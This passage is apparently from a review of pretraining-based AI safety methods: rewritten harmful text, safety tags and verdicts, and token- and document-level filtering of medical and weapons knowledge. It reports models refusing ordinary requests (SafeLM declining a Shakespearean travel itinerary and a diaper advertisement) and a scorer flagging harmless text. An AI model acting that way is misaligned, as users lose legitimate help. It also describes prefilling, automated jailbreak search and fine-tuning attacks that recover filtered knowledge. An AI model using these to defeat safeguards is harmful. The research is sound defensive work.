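Maini and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but the comparison measures only compliance, so the model might still recognize harm as well as before.

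The later rows show a much clearer benefit from the added data. Rewritten text reduced successful requests by 10.2 points, adding refusal dialogues reduced them by another 8.5, and adding moral lessons by another 5.1. The paper claims that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but their gain was the smallest of the three, although the total was lowest once they were added. Since the researchers added each kind of text to the previous ones, the table can't show how well any of them would work alone. The refusal dialogues resemble the later refusal training, so they may have helped by giving the model more practice.

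The TriviaQA score was lower with rewritten text than without it, which doesn't support the claim that rewriting preserves knowledge a filter would lose.

Adding the tags and using SafeBeam further reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded, from 20% to about 8%. A model that saw the tags only in fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time, and Maini and colleagues conclude that tags need to be present in pretraining. But that model had ordinary pretraining, while the 8% model was apparently also pretrained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The drop from 20% to 8% is therefore a better estimate of what the tags and SafeBeam contributed.

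### When to introduce the new text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the previous one, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten text and refusals were introduced. Models trained on safe text only until they switched, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, to a mixture that included the rewritten text and refusals. Some models never switched. The team trained one set of models with harmfulness tags and one without.

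With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% produced the least harmful text, and the one that never switched produced the most. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at 20% worked best. These results confirm that adding explanations and refusals to safe text helps, but they don't retest whether filtering alone is worse than no filtering, because none of the models trained on raw data.

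Sam and colleagues also fitted linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text, which comes closer to testing recognition. The probes worked slightly better on models that had switched earlier, and the advantage was larger with tags. They separated the text most clearly in the model trained on tagged text from the start. This is consistent with the idea that a model represents harm more distinctly if it has seen harm described and labelled. However, the probe labels came from the same kind of model-generated safety score that was used to choose which text to tag, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned that scoring system.

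The model with the clearest separation was the safest with SafeBeam, which directly uses the model's predicted probability of the tag, but not with ordinary sampling. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

It is unclear why a delay should help. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may integrate lessons about harm more deeply once it has learned general language and facts. They acknowledge that models that switched earlier also saw more of the new text, but note that safety did not rise or fall steadily with the amount. The error bands for ordinary sampling appear to cover only repeated sampling from the same models, so with just four start times, a difference between two training runs could look like an effect of timing.

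Their results on factual questions differ from the earlier ones. The model trained on the mixture from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, against 6.0% for the safe-only model, which would fit the claim that rewritten text restores lost knowledge. But the two papers' scores are so far apart that the testing conditions must have differed, and together the papers don't settle the claim.

### A verdict every hundred words

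A harmfulness tag is placed at a random position, so it can appear before the harmful passage it is meant to mark. *Beyond Safe Data* (Jinhan Li, Kexian Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a verdict directly after the text it describes, a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining.

The researchers split each document at sentence boundaries into segments of up to 100 words. A small moderation model, Qwen3Guard, classified each segment, and the researchers inserted the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" after it, adding a category such as violence if it was unsafe. After each unsafe label, they also inserted the end-of-text token. A model trained on this data therefore learns to label each segment it writes and to stop if the label is "Unsafe". The researchers used the same format in fine-tuning, where each answer begins with a label for the user's request.

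The experiments used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To test recognition, two models classified answers as safe or unsafe. One had been trained on verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the other only in fine-tuning.

| Verdicts in training | Unsafe answers caught (%) | Unsafe labels that were correct (%) | F1 |
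|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.35 | 97.75 | 88.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 91.22 | 94.89 | 93.02 |

Out of 1,000 unsafe answers, the first model would miss 196 and the second 88. The first would also wrongly flag about 18 safe answers, and the second about 49. For a moderator, catching 108 more unsafe answers would usually be worth about 31 more false flags.

Both models trained on the same documents, so the comparison does not test whether a model needs harmful text. The difference was in the verdicts, which came from Qwen3Guard. On the same tests, Qwen3Guard caught 91.3% of unsafe answers, almost exactly the share that the new model caught. The new model seems to have copied Qwen3Guard's judgment, and presumably its mistakes too.

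The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Including verdicts in pretraining helped at every size, but models given verdicts only in fine-tuning improved quickly with size, much as Wu had predicted.

Jinhan Li and colleagues then attacked the 1.7-billion-parameter models in two ways. In the first, called prefilling, the attacker starts the model's answer with a few words of compliance. The second is the automated search for harmful inputs that Kenneth Li and colleagues used on the 4chan models. The table gives the share of attacks that produced an unsafe answer.

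| Verdicts in training | Prefilling (%) | Automated attack on AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.24 | 35.70 |
| Pretraining only | 65.45 | 60.15 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.68 | 7.41 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 7.47 | 1.56 |

Pretraining on verdicts alone gave no protection, and the automated attack worked much better on the model trained this way than on the ordinary one. Jinhan Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the pretraining and fine-tuning formats. The model had practiced judging text over billions of tokens, but its fine-tuning included no judging. Fine-tuning on verdicts provided most of the benefit, and also including them in pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half.

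The protection also depended on who controlled the model afterwards. The researchers assumed that a company lets customers fine-tune its model, but mixes some of its own safety examples into their data and starts each answer with the token that opens a verdict. Under those conditions, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't impose either condition.

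### Side effects and poisons

All of these experiments use real web text, so nobody can say exactly what the models have learned about harm. Jinhan Li and colleagues therefore built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health effects, some of them unsafe. They generated sentences that link drugs, alone or in pairs, to their effects.

The researchers classified links between drugs and dangerous effects by direction. They treated "Drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless because it warns about a side effect, but they treated an answer to the question of which drug causes heart failure as harmful because it could help a poisoner. For safe effects, they accepted both directions.

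They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, varying the filter. They then fine-tuned every model to answer acceptable questions and refuse the poisoner's questions. Direct requests failed on every model, as they had on the real models, so the researchers tried prefilling and, separately, further fine-tuning on harmless examples.

A narrow filter removed every sentence that went from an unsafe effect to its cause. Prefilling still extracted the right poison 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning, requests succeeded 43.2% of the time. The training data contained no answers of this kind, but it still described the side effects. Sentences about safe effects had also taught the model to go from an effect to a drug, so it could combine the two.

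A broader filter, which removed every sentence that mentioned an unsafe effect, brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on acceptable questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Jinhan Li and colleagues say that the filter left the model with too little data to answer well. A simpler explanation is that some of the acceptable questions were about unsafe side effects, and the filter had removed the answers. If the three types of acceptable question counted equally and were equally difficult, losing all knowledge of side effects and nothing else would have reduced accuracy to about 49%. Accuracy fell by less than that, so the filter need not have damaged the model's other knowledge. But facts about side effects are useful in themselves, since doctors need the same information that a poisoner could misuse.

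Rewriting did worse than the narrow filter. The researchers replaced each poisoner's sentence with one that described the unsafe effect as dangerous. Prefilling then succeeded 43% of the time, and requests made after harmless fine-tuning succeeded 62% of the time. The model had evidently still learned which drug caused which effect, despite the warnings.

Combining the narrow filter with verdicts worked best. Prefilling succeeded 7.6% of the time, requests after fine-tuning succeeded 2.2% of the time, and accuracy on acceptable questions was 75%. In this world, unlike in the web-text experiment, most of the benefit came from the verdicts in pretraining. When the model saw verdicts only in fine-tuning, prefilling succeeded 44.2% of the time.

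MedSafetyWorld makes filtering easier than it is in practice, because the researchers knew which sentences were harmful and could remove all of them. Whether a sentence is harmful also depends only on its direction, which is rarely true of real requests. But its main lesson about rewriting probably still applies in practice. A rewriter can replace an insult with an explanation without losing anything of value, but if it follows an instruction to keep all the core ideas of a nerve-agent paper, it will keep the synthesis route and add a warning.

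Maini and colleagues reduce this risk by turning the most harmful text into refusals, which don't have to repeat the recipe. Yet their classifiers scored a quarter of the text that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or above as below 3, so some dangerous text could reach the rewriter. A dry technical paper might score 0, because much of the rubric concerns offensive language and adult themes. Their test of harmful requests might not reveal the problem, because it checked whether an answer was an instance of the harmful behaviour, not whether its technical content was correct.

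### Borrowed judgment and excessive caution

Every recent method here depends on a model that already recognizes harm. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the text for *Safety Pretraining*, and Qwen3Guard wrote the verdicts for *Beyond Safe Data*. These experiments show only that a developer can pass on an existing model's judgment through the pretraining data. They can't establish that a model could learn to recognize harm from explanations and labels alone if no model had ever been trained on the originals.

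That judgment can be poor. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama models as safety scorers, the models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that people had scored 0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses that joked about a "massive glowing ball sending radiation right at you", citing self-harm and radiation exposure. They chose other models for the scoring but still used Llama-3.1-8B to write the explanations and moral lessons, and a model trained on them may learn to be equally overcautious.

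The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. The introduction to *Safety Pretraining* reports a modest loss of helpfulness, but a later section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Sam and colleagues found that introducing the new text earlier made models slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests. With SafeBeam, introducing it earlier made models refuse slightly more of these requests, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

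Jinhan Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, and found it less helpful than their own models. It gave a compliant and helpful answer to 88.7% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model and 96% for their model trained with verdicts. SafeLM declined to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and an advertisement for diapers on the grounds that children were involved. It followed precise instructions about half as often as the ordinary model.

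Some of that difference may come from fine-tuning, since SafeLM had different instruction data from the other two models. SafeLM was not simply less useful, since a judge preferred its answers to reference answers 38% of the time, compared with about 23% for the other two. But in the same study, prefilling made SafeLM produce an unsafe answer 60.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 64.2% for the ordinary model. The judge counted any sign of willingness to comply as unsafe, a stricter standard than Maini and colleagues used, and the researchers were testing a competitor to their own method.

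Developers can also rely mainly on training after pretraining to teach refusals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters and public weights. The company pretrained it on 23.8 trillion curated tokens and later used reinforcement learning to train it for safety. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, so over-refusal is not limited to models that learned about harm from rewritten text. These figures are for the finished model and don't separate the effects of the pretraining data from those of later training.

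## Filtering out a whole field of knowledge: the medicine experiments

Labels and rewriting keep harmful text in the corpus in some form. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a dangerous subject has to remove the text, and the model may then fail to recognize questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests this most directly. They filtered medicine out of the training data for a series of models, then tried to teach the models to refuse medical questions. The filter that removed the most medical knowledge made refusals easier to teach than in an unfiltered model. Deleting whole medical documents removed much less knowledge and led the model to refuse harmless requests as well.

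### Medicine as a stand-in

Small models learn so little about building weapons that filtering out weapons knowledge would hardly change their test scores. Rathi and Radford note that some existing tests of dangerous knowledge need abilities that appear only in large models, which cost far more to train. Medicine is common in web text, and a model with about a billion parameters learns enough of it to measure. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a developer would want to keep, so researchers can check how much a medical filter reduces what the model learns about biology.

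The researchers mostly used the topics of three medical exams to decide what counted as medicine. They classed symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology as medical, and left psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and wellness in the corpus. The filtered text could therefore still cover how an epidemic spreads through a city, but not what the virus does to a patient.

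### Labelling words instead of pages

A filter that removes whole medical documents deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical facts scattered through pages about other things. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

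To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. Theirs came from work on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the roughly 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active at four or more standard deviations above their mean. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one of the features was active at all, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" can therefore receive the label, not just "catheter".

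Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier draws on two small language models, one reading text forwards and the other backwards, because the words that show whether a "virus" infects people or computers may come after it. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 against the original labels and got about 11% of tokens wrong.

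### Three filters and one sentence

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Sam missed the final because the doctor gave him penicillin for an infected knee", and the classifier labels the last five words as medical. The table shows what a model would learn from this sentence under each of the three filters Rathi and Radford compared.

| Filter | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
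| None | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering | The whole sentence if the page is about football, nothing if it is a page of medical advice | Every word it reads |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | The words up to "him" |
| Token removal | The words up to "him", then placeholders | The words up to "him" |

Document filtering keeps the football page, so the model still learns that doctors give penicillin for infections. Loss masking stops the model from learning to write the medical words, but the model still reads them as context for what comes next. If the following sentence says that Sam was back in training within a week, the model can learn something about what penicillin does. Token removal prevents both, so the model learns only that doctors give people something.

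### What the models no longer knew

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and expressed the loss of medical knowledge as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = C_f / C_b,

where C_f is the computation spent on the filtered model and C_b is the computation with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

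These ratios can be converted to model sizes by assuming that the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so that computation grows with the square of the model's size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal would then predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the one with document filtering would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

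The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and left scores in other subjects unchanged. In a separate series of smaller models, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began after 40% of training than when it began at the start.

The models' answers to ordinary health questions show more clearly what they had lost. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The model with document filtering also attributed it to food, but named the wrong bacteria. The model with loss masking said the causes were "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The model with token removal described botulism as a new or larger cell resulting from cell division.

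None of these models answered "I don't know." A user might dismiss the answer about social media, but the answer about undercooked meat sounds sensible and could mislead someone. Refusal training is meant to prevent such answers.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

The researchers first checked whether the filtered models could still recognize medicine. They fitted a linear probe to each model's activations on about 2 million tokens to separate medical tokens from the rest. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones. The gap was clearer in small models trained with token filtering, but it closed as model size increased.

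They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already learned to chat, to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests. The health questions came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common consumer questions such as whether lung cancer can be cured, and the everyday requests came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on held-out examples from both sets.

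The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the model with loss masking refused them slightly less often. Neither refused everyday requests notably more often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering did not learn to distinguish the two kinds of request well, and refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

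Since no model can refuse more than 100% of questions, a doubled refusal rate means that the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the health questions. It had just been trained to refuse exactly this kind of question, so the training was evidently light or the model was slow to learn from it. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model learns to refuse from limited training. With more examples, the unfiltered model might well have caught up, and the advantage of token removal would then be that the model needs less training to refuse.

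In a second version, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The model with token removal again refused health questions much more often than the unfiltered model, and loss masking again made little difference. But the model with document filtering now rarely refused everyday requests, and it refused health questions only slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Its earlier failure therefore depended at least partly on the form of the refusal. Perhaps switching between two styles of prose was difficult for the model, although Rathi and Radford do not investigate this. The result for token removal is much more reliable than the result for document filtering because it appeared in both versions.

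### Familiar and unfamiliar words

These results seem to contradict Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at identifying toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the words of a removed field are unfamiliar to the model, while the words in an insult are not. Refusal training can then teach the model to refuse when the words are unfamiliar, which is a simple and very consistent signal.

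The comparison between the two token filters supports a slightly narrower version of this account. The model trained with loss masking also lost a great deal of medical knowledge, but it learned to refuse no better than the unfiltered model. Unlike the model trained with token removal, it received medical words as input throughout training. Lacking medical knowledge evidently wasn't enough to make refusals easier to learn, since the advantage appeared only when the words in the question were new to the model as input.

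Document filtering fits the account less well. The document-filtered model was trained on fewer medical words than the unfiltered model but more than the token-removal model, so it should have performed between the two. With prose refusals, it did worse than both. This result could come from one unusual pretrained model, because the three random seeds varied only the refusal training, not the much more expensive pretraining.

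The test questions also made the task easy. The HealthSearchQA examples that Rathi and Radford publish are all short questions about illness, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions to write, list or explain something, so a model could tell many of them apart by their form. Every model had this advantage, so it doesn't explain why the filters produced different results. But it does make the low refusal rates on everyday requests weak evidence of how the models would handle requests close to the boundary.

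A stricter test could use the researchers' definition of medicine, since their filter kept text about pregnancy but removed text about kidney disease. If unfamiliar words trigger the refusals, a model trained with token removal should answer a question about morning sickness more readily than one about kidney stones, although both are health questions. A second test could remove two unrelated fields, such as medicine and law, and train the model to refuse only medical questions. If the model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions in general, it would refuse legal questions too. This might suit a developer who wanted both fields gone, but the model might also refuse questions about a new film or a small town missing from its training data.

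### Telling one medical question from another

If Rathi and Radford's explanation is right, and medicine is mainly unfamiliar text to filtered models, those models should be worse at telling one part of medicine from another. To test this, they fitted probes to models with 61 million parameters, using papers on neurology and infectious disease from medRxiv, a site where medical researchers share work before publication. The probes separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well in filtered and unfiltered models. But they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the models with token filtering than in the others.

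Document filtering did less damage to this ability, presumably because the model still trained on text about brains and infections in the pages the filter kept. This leftover text makes document filtering less effective at removing knowledge, but it may also preserve some of the model's understanding of how the field is organized.

However, the probe results are reported only for very small models, with 61 million parameters. Small models with token filtering also had trouble recognizing medicine as a whole, and that problem faded as models got larger. The difficulty within medicine might fade too.

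If it does persist, a model could recognize a field and still be unable to refuse selectively within it. For example, one user might ask how to make a nerve agent, while a farmer might ask whether a related pesticide could be making her ill. If a developer has removed everything about chemicals that attack the nerves from the training data, both questions contain words the model doesn't know. Refusal training could teach the model to decline both, but would have little basis for teaching it to decline the first and answer the farmer.

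Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed subjects. They consider coarse control good enough for refusal training, because the model only has to refuse when it has no answer. That is reasonable when a whole field has been removed, since the farmer loses nothing by a refusal if the alternative is advice as poor as the answer about botulism and social media.

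The result is less reassuring if the developer removes only the dangerous part of a field. A narrow filter might remove papers on making viruses more transmissible but leave vaccine research in place. The model would then know enough to help a vaccine researcher, so refusing her would deny her useful help. Dangerous questions would also look more familiar to the model, because vaccine papers use nearly all the same words. As the filter gets narrower, deciding what to refuse becomes more like judging toxicity. The advantage that Rathi and Radford found for token removal may therefore shrink where a developer most needs selective refusals.

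Evidence that knowledge helps with such refusals comes from an experiment on chat models with their knowledge intact. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) used WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the harmless virology questions in MMLU. The two sets of questions overlap heavily in a model's activations. In a two-dimensional summary of Qwen2.5-14B's activations, 43% of the harmless questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones.

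The experiments compared ordinary refusal training with a method called Token Inoculation. Token Inoculation first continues pretraining on biology papers, with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer each hazardous question if the token is present and to refuse if it is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the token, so users should get refusals. The method assumes that users cannot obtain the model's weights.

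On multiple-choice questions, the model refused 97 of the 166 harmless virology questions after ordinary refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. The table gives the results when the models wrote their own answers.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Harmless virology questions refused (%) | Harmless virology questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added refusal training | 0.5 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
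| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |

Token Inoculation reduced refusals of harmless questions by 18 percentage points and refusals of hazardous ones by 7. Part of the improvement therefore comes from refusing less overall, but most of it comes from better selection. Lee and colleagues measure this with

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused),

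which is 0 if a model refuses both kinds equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. By this formula, ordinary refusal training scores 0.49 in the table and Token Inoculation 0.66.

They also varied how much the model knew by changing the share of hazardous answers in fine-tuning that were correct, from 30% to 100%, while keeping everything else the same. Across 24 training runs, models that answered hazardous questions more accurately with the special token were also more selective in their refusals without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate, and training a model on false virology may confuse it in ways that filtering out virology would not. All of the models had also been trained on text about viruses during their original pretraining, so the experiment can't show how selective a model would be if that text had been filtered out.

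Still, the result points in the same direction as Rathi and Radford's probes. Knowing a field seems to help a model draw distinctions within it, while recognizing that something belongs to the field takes much less knowledge.

### Applying the results to weapons

A search of later work found no replication of the refusal experiment, so the main result rests on one set of models. *DETER* reuses the medicine setup in models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, but tests how well they predict text and exam answers and how quickly an attacker can teach them medicine. It confirms that token removal suppresses medical knowledge more than document filtering does, though its figures are less favourable to token removal than the original figures.

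Both papers measured how much medical text an attacker must fine-tune a filtered model on before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford's figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter models imply that token removal required about nine times as much text as document filtering. For the largest models in *DETER*, token removal required about twice as much (230,000 tokens compared with 100,000). The ratios may differ because the papers used different models and training methods. But 230,000 tokens is only a few books' worth of text, which anyone with a model's weights could supply. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the style of medical papers, so predicting them equally well doesn't necessarily mean that the model has regained all of the medical knowledge.

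The side effects were also larger than Rathi and Radford's account suggests. In the largest models, each filter covered 20% of tokens. Token removal raised the loss on medical exam answers by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. The damage to medicine was about three times the damage to biology in both cases, so token removal had a stronger effect without being more selective. A test of Rathi and Radford's claim that token removal offers a better tradeoff would compare it with a document filter strict enough to do equal damage to medicine. That filter might harm biology more than token removal did.

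Medicine also differs from weapons knowledge in ways that affect refusals. Medicine has its own vocabulary and supplied nearly a fifth of the documents, while dangerous chemistry or biology makes up a far smaller part of most corpora and shares its vocabulary with legitimate science. The health questions were also harmless, so the models learned to refuse a topic rather than to judge whether a request could hurt someone. A developer could still have a model refuse the whole topic of nerve agents, since few people need detailed technical help with it, but not virology or computer security.

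Accurate labels may also be harder to obtain for weapons. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the medical labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. But token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on token labels, so a developer may not need a sparse autoencoder with suitable features for every dangerous subject.

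Some evidence suggests that dangerous knowledge is concentrated enough for token filtering to target it. *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes an experiment on one of the biology-filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biological threats, and estimated how much each token improved its score on a test of that knowledge. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. A topic classifier would not necessarily pick the same influential tokens. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own classifier finds tokens about medicine and may miss others that help a model learn it.

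It is also unclear whether the results will hold in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from search results that a user gives it. Filtering would then do less to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge. The advantage in refusal training could also disappear, because it seems to depend on the subject's words being unfamiliar to the model.

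## Weapons-knowledge filters and what their tests show about recognition

Two groups have published experiments that filtered out text about weapons themselves, rather than using medicine as a stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both cases, the filtered models knew less about weapons and lost little else. Neither group tested whether the models could recognize a dangerous request or learn to refuse one, so the evidence on recognition has to come from tests designed for other purposes.

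### The biology filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were half web text and half more specialized material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples.

The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning science that is harmless in itself but necessary for work on a biological weapon. The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as containing such knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of them, and the researchers narrowed these terms to a list of 6,178. This broad list included "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells". On a test set that included web pages, the list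 caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

The strong filter deleted every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept about half of them. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once so that every model received the same number of training tokens. Even the most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

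### What the models did not learn

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. One question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist would also need to know. The researchers set aside 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models had all answered them correctly from the options alone. They also used a cloze version, in which the model is given only the question. They calculated how likely the model was to write each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely one as its choice.

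The table gives the percentage of correct answers. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 |
| WMDP-Bio, without the 405 questions | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 |
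| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, so subtracting 25 points from each score makes the loss of knowledge easier to judge. On the harder set of multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing and the weak filter removed 50%. On the cloze version, the strong filter removed all of that advantage and the weak filter removed 84%.

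The cloze result is probably a better measure of what the models knew, because a model given four options can often rule some out without knowing the answer. Ruling out options also seems to depend on having read about biology. On the 405 questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, the unfiltered model scored 73%, while the filtered models scored 49% and 57%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did worse only because the filter had also removed biology exams, leaving them less used to the format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 practice questions from other sources. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap remained.

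The filters did little damage to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weakly filtered model's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper lists the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.87, which would reduce the gain to about 2 points.

Such a filter may be less effective in practice. Its word list came partly from papers that the test's creators had used to write the questions, so the researchers were filtering for knowledge very close to what they later tested. A developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge doesn't know in advance which questions an attacker will ask.

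### Retraining the models

To test how well the filters would protect a model with public weights, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the expert-selected papers for 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens over two passes through the same text. The filtered models' scores rose but, according to the team's blog post, remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a form of training after pretraining that disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. The unfiltered model's score returned to its original level after a little fine-tuning on the biology papers. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which contained no lessons on biological threats, quickly undid the protection. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

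This looks much better than the result in *DETER*, where 230,000 tokens or fewer undid the medical filters in the largest models. But *DETER* measured recovery by how well a model predicted medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to questions. The subjects and model sizes also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the choice of test.

Retraining on 305 million tokens is also not very difficult, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main problem would be finding suitable text, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure overstates the difficulty of this attack, because the papers came from PubMed, a public database, and an attacker could find similar ones with a word list much like the researchers'. Collecting material that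 would directly help someone build a weapon should be much harder, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. A small classifier scored every document, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. At their preferred threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8% in a model they describe only as medium-sized.

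They call this a 33% reduction. The score fell by only 2.9 points, or 8.6% of 33.7, but the percentage is again relative to guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33.

The calculation is correct, and subtracting the score for guessing is reasonable. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.4 for each score. If those are standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters produced reductions of 42% to 46% on the full set of biology questions, where the unfiltered model scored much higher.

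The filter caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The chemistry and biology result is the most impressive because those are the harmless subjects closest to the filtered text. The mathematics results were noisier than the others and varied with the threshold.

Chen and colleagues also give F1 scores for recognizing dangerous text, but for the classifiers that did the filtering, not the models trained on the filtered data. Their best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written rules, scored 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The test documents were artificial answers, written by a language model, to harmless science questions and to questions from WMDP. When the researchers used Sonnet as a second check on documents from the real corpus, the resulting filter slightly raised the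 trained model's score on weapons questions. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. In recognition tests generally, a high score on tidy examples may be weak evidence of good performance on ordinary text.

### Tests of knowledge and tests of refusal

These scores measure whether a model can pick the right answer, not whether it would try to answer a user who asked or notice that the question was dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models no chat or refusal training, so there were no refusals to count. Chen and colleagues measured harmful ability only with multiple-choice questions.

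The table sets these experiments beside the earlier ones that removed whole documents.

| Text removed | Effect on knowledge of the subject | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
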